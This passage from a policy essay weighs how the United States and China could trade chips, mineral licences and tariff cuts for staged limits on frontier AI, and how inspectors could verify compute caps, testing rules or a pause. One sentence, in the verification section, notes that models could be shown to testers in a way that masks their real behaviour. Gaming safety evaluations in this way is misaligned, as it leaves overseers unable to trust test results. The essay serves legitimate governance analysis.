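The result depends on how much the chips help. If they raised the follower's chance of catching up only to 40%, its outside option would be 28.8 and it would stay in the agreement. Above about 43%, it would leave. Fearon makes a related point in a footnote about territory, where the problem arises only if even the smallest possible transfer greatly changes a state's chances in war. Washington could likewise send chips in small batches and stop if China broke the terms. But the batches add up, so it would have to keep the total small enough that China's chance of catching up stayed below that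 level. It could send more as the older chips became obsolete.

### Which payments can either side take back?

| Payment | Given by | What happens if the giver stops | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | United States | Deliveries end | The chips, and any models trained on them |
| Chips rented in monitored data centres | United States, with the host country | The customer loses access | Models it has already trained and copied |
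| Mineral licences | China | Factories run short within weeks or months | Any stocks that buyers have built up |
| Tariff cuts | Either | Tariffs return | Profits from earlier sales |

Renting chips to China solves much of the problem with offering chips in exchange for limits on AI, because Washington can cut off the supply. It restricted such rentals in its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates in *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that rentals of this kind supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. Chinese technology shares in Hong Kong fell 13% in two weeks, according to the Mint opinion article *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*.

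The owner of a rented chip can also see some of how the customer uses it. The Hindustan Times column *The Jensen Huang Panic* argues that offshore data centres gave the United States a possible view of the data flowing in and out. An agreement could require data centres to report the size of each Chinese training job. Rental would still not be fully reversible, because Washington can't take back a model that has left on a hard drive. The column also describes Chinese engineers carrying hard drives of model software and training data through Southeast Asian airports.

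A benefit that Washington can withdraw is safer for Washington but riskier for Beijing. China might hold back its AI companies for a year and then lose the rented chips anyway, perhaps because of an unrelated dispute. In the example, where the promised benefit is worth 10, the follower would refuse the deal if it saw more than a 35% chance of keeping to the freeze and never receiving the benefit.

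China's export licences for minerals could reduce the risk that the United States would break its promise. If Washington stopped keeping its side of the agreement, China could stop approving exports of magnets. A large American stockpile would weaken that threat, and China would then have less reason to trust the promise.

Tariff cuts are the easiest payment to withdraw, but they are probably too small to pay for a freeze on their own.

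### A staged exchange

The two governments could need less trust if they divided the deal into small steps. For example, they could spread the freeze described earlier and a payment of 10 evenly over ten quarters, using money or tariff cuts instead of chips. Each quarter, the follower would give up 0.65 and receive 1, while the leader would gain 1.45 and pay 1. Both would benefit every quarter, and a side that was cheated could stop after losing about a tenth of what was at stake.

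The table shows one possible sequence, which neither government has proposed. China would keep issuing mineral licences throughout. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, has drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would also build up in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

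| Step | AI measure in both countries | American payment | How each side checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Governments list their large data centres | Delay of the proposed 20% tariff by three months | Satellite images, electricity use and intelligence |
| 2 | Companies test new models before release | Tariff cuts, renewed each quarter | Observers repeat a sample of the tests |
| 3 | Companies keep training runs below a cap set above today's largest | Licences for rented chips, renewed each quarter | Inspectors visit listed data centres and interview staff |
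| 4 | Companies accept a lower cap or a pause | Larger rentals, and perhaps small batches of older chips | Inspectors also search for hidden data centres |

The sequence would be most likely to fail between the second and third steps, because the cap would be the first step that required either country to give up much. A government that feared the later steps could refuse to continue while keeping what it had already received.

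Slow detection would also let violators keep collecting benefits. If inspectors took a year to find a secret training run, a company could collect four quarterly payments while breaking the rules. Disputes over other subjects could also disrupt the agreement. If Washington raised tariffs because of factory overcapacity, Beijing might treat that as a breach and stop cooperating with inspectors. The inspectors would then not know whether Beijing was protesting or hiding something.

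A fixed end date would create another weakness, because in the last quarter neither side would have any future benefits to lose by cheating. The governments could avoid this by having the arrangement renew automatically unless one of them objected.

Small steps would protect neither side if AI progress suddenly accelerated. Fearon describes two gunmen who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't make them trustworthy, because the victim can't retaliate. If three months of secret work could produce a decisive lead through recursive self-improvement, a quarterly check would come too late. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this kind of problem could even lead states to attack pre-emptively as a rival approached superintelligence.

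### What would inspectors have to check?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not been peer reviewed, divide the task into four parts. Inspectors would have to establish that:

1. developers produced the models they declared in the way they claimed;
2. those models have the required properties, such as passing a safety test;
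3. known data centres did no other large AI work;
4. nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

A government that wanted to cheat would cheat where inspectors were least likely to catch it, so the system would be only about as reliable as its weakest part.

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check compliance. AI chips could keep secure records of their own work, devices on network cables could read the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure electricity use and other physical signs. Inspectors could also rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these sources soon, but nobody can say how well they would work against a state determined to hide something. As of July 2025, engineers had not built or thoroughly tested many of the technical tools, and Baker and colleagues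 expected that states could get round them unless much more research was done.

China would have reason to distrust records kept by American-designed chips. It has already objected to Nvidia's ability to track its hardware, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026). Separate devices that both countries had examined might be easier to accept.

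To verify a compute cap, inspectors would need to know how many chips a company used, how fast they ran and for how long. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that researchers favour measuring training compute because it is easier to monitor than a model's size. But they disagree about whether to count the computing used to improve a model after its initial training. Reinforcement learning happens at that stage, so a cap that excluded it would miss much of the training.

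MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Many existing models took more than the upper limit to train. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could still use existing models. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip completed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the upper limit.

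A cap on training computation also becomes less effective as methods improve. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²² after three years. The draft would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for that research, and inspectors would rely partly on interviewing them.

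Under a testing rule, inspectors would have to confirm that the model a company tested was the one it later used, and that the company reported the results honestly. They could begin with public releases, which are easy to see. But Baker and colleagues warn that tests on public products would miss models that companies use only internally, and that a dishonest company might recognise the testers and show them safer behaviour. Even perfect inspection could only show that a company had followed the rule, and the rule might still allow a dangerous model.

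A pause that banned all large training runs would be simple to state, and inspectors would not have to measure whether a run was slightly over a size limit. They would still have to tell forbidden training from permitted use of existing models on the same chips. This may be especially hard for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time answering questions, as it does when serving customers. A pause would also make hidden data centres more important, because a secret project would face no open competition.

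A testing rule limited to public releases therefore looks like the easiest of the three to start with. A pause that both countries could rely on would require a nearly complete record of where the world's AI chips are.

### When inspection reveals too much

Better inspection can make a deal harder to reach. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state can exploit what it learns. If inspectors would need to see more than the other state can safely show, no deal is possible.

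In their model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing of value beyond whether each side is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. So the main obstacle is what else inspectors would learn. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it thought the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other countries were never sure that the programmes had ended, and this uncertainty contributed to the war in 2003.

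States have often limited weapons that rivals could observe from outside. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The great powers had more success limiting large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

Limits on AI seem hard to verify without exposing secrets. A data centre contains model weights, customers' data and perhaps military work. An inspector with full access could prove that a company was keeping to a cap, but could also steal the model. The danger is greater for American companies because their models are better. China would have to reveal where its chips are, including any that smugglers had supplied, and Washington could use the list to tighten its export controls. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspection to threaten a closed state more than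 an open one, because it can expose many things that a free press would already have reported in an open state.

Technical tools might reduce the conflict. Baker and colleagues propose small computing centres that both sides would physically secure. Equipment there could analyse a data centre's records and show inspectors whether a company had complied, without revealing the model. If this worked, China and the United States could accept much closer monitoring. But both would have to trust the equipment, including its chips.

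The two countries could instead limit something that satellites can see, such as the construction of very large data centres. That would be easier to check than a cap on training, but it would also restrict harmless uses of AI. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma for arms control, since states want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses.

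### Could an American president keep the promise?

Congress could stop a president from delivering the chips he had promised. Esposito and Sergi describe a House version of the AI Overwatch Act, advanced by the Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026, that would give both chambers 30 days to review and potentially block each licence to sell advanced AI chips to foreign adversaries. It would also require officials to refuse licences for chips more powerful than the H200. Under such a law, Congress would have several chances to end a staged exchange that delivered chips in several batches.

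Members of both parties have opposed chip sales or threatened to. In 2025 the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether Washington would next sell China aircraft carriers and take a cut of the price. The Republican senator Lindsey Graham said he didn't mind normal business with China but would oppose the sales if someone proved they would speed up China's military development, according to WBUR's *A strange turn in the AI chip race with China* (2026). Some members might accept the sales in return for a strict AI limit, but no one has been able to make that argument so far because Trump sold the chips for a share of the revenue.

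A president could avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement instead of a treaty, but his successor could cancel it, as Trump did with the Iran agreement. If the follower expected the concessions to stop when Trump's term ends in January 2029, it would count only those due before then, and might plan to leave the freeze at the same time. Congress could make the concessions more durable by passing a law that guaranteed tariff cuts while inspectors reported compliance, because a new president could not cancel a law on his own.

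No legislature can block Xi, so he could deliver on a promise faster than Trump could. But nobody inside China could make him keep it. Beijing would therefore fear that American politics might stop the promised easing of trade and technology controls, while Washington would fear that Beijing might quietly resume AI training.

The current truce already faces some of these pressures. The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could test it.

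### Can other countries weaken a bilateral deal?

A Chinese company could break a cap by training its model in a third country. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. Inspectors would need permission to enter data centres there. These countries earn money from Chinese customers and would not receive the tariff cuts that Washington and Beijing had exchanged, so they might need a separate payment to agree to inspections.

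Renting chips inside the United States would avoid this problem. The November rule on overseas data centres does not apply there, and ChinaTalk warned that this loophole could let China's rented computing move from Malaysia to the suburbs of Washington. In a staged exchange, that move could be an advantage, because American officials could watch the chips and cut off access without asking another government. But Chinese companies would have to keep their data and models on American soil, which Beijing might forbid.

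Verification would also depend on the countries that make the chips. MIRI's draft would require tracking new chips from the factory, which is feasible because a few companies dominate production. But the most important one, TSMC, is in Taiwan, and Beijing would object to any agreement that treated Taiwan as a state. TSMC might have to give its records to the United States or to an international body that did not require Taiwan to be a member.

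For now, a deal between Washington and Beijing would cover most frontier developers. Charlie Andrade estimates in China Focus that perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries own the frontier chips and models, while about 50,000 exporters were involved in the earlier trade war. The smaller number makes it easier to apply rules to AI companies than it was to control trade. But a deal between the two countries may not cover most frontier developers for long. MIRI's researchers expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would then have to persuade or force others to join, or resume development themselves.
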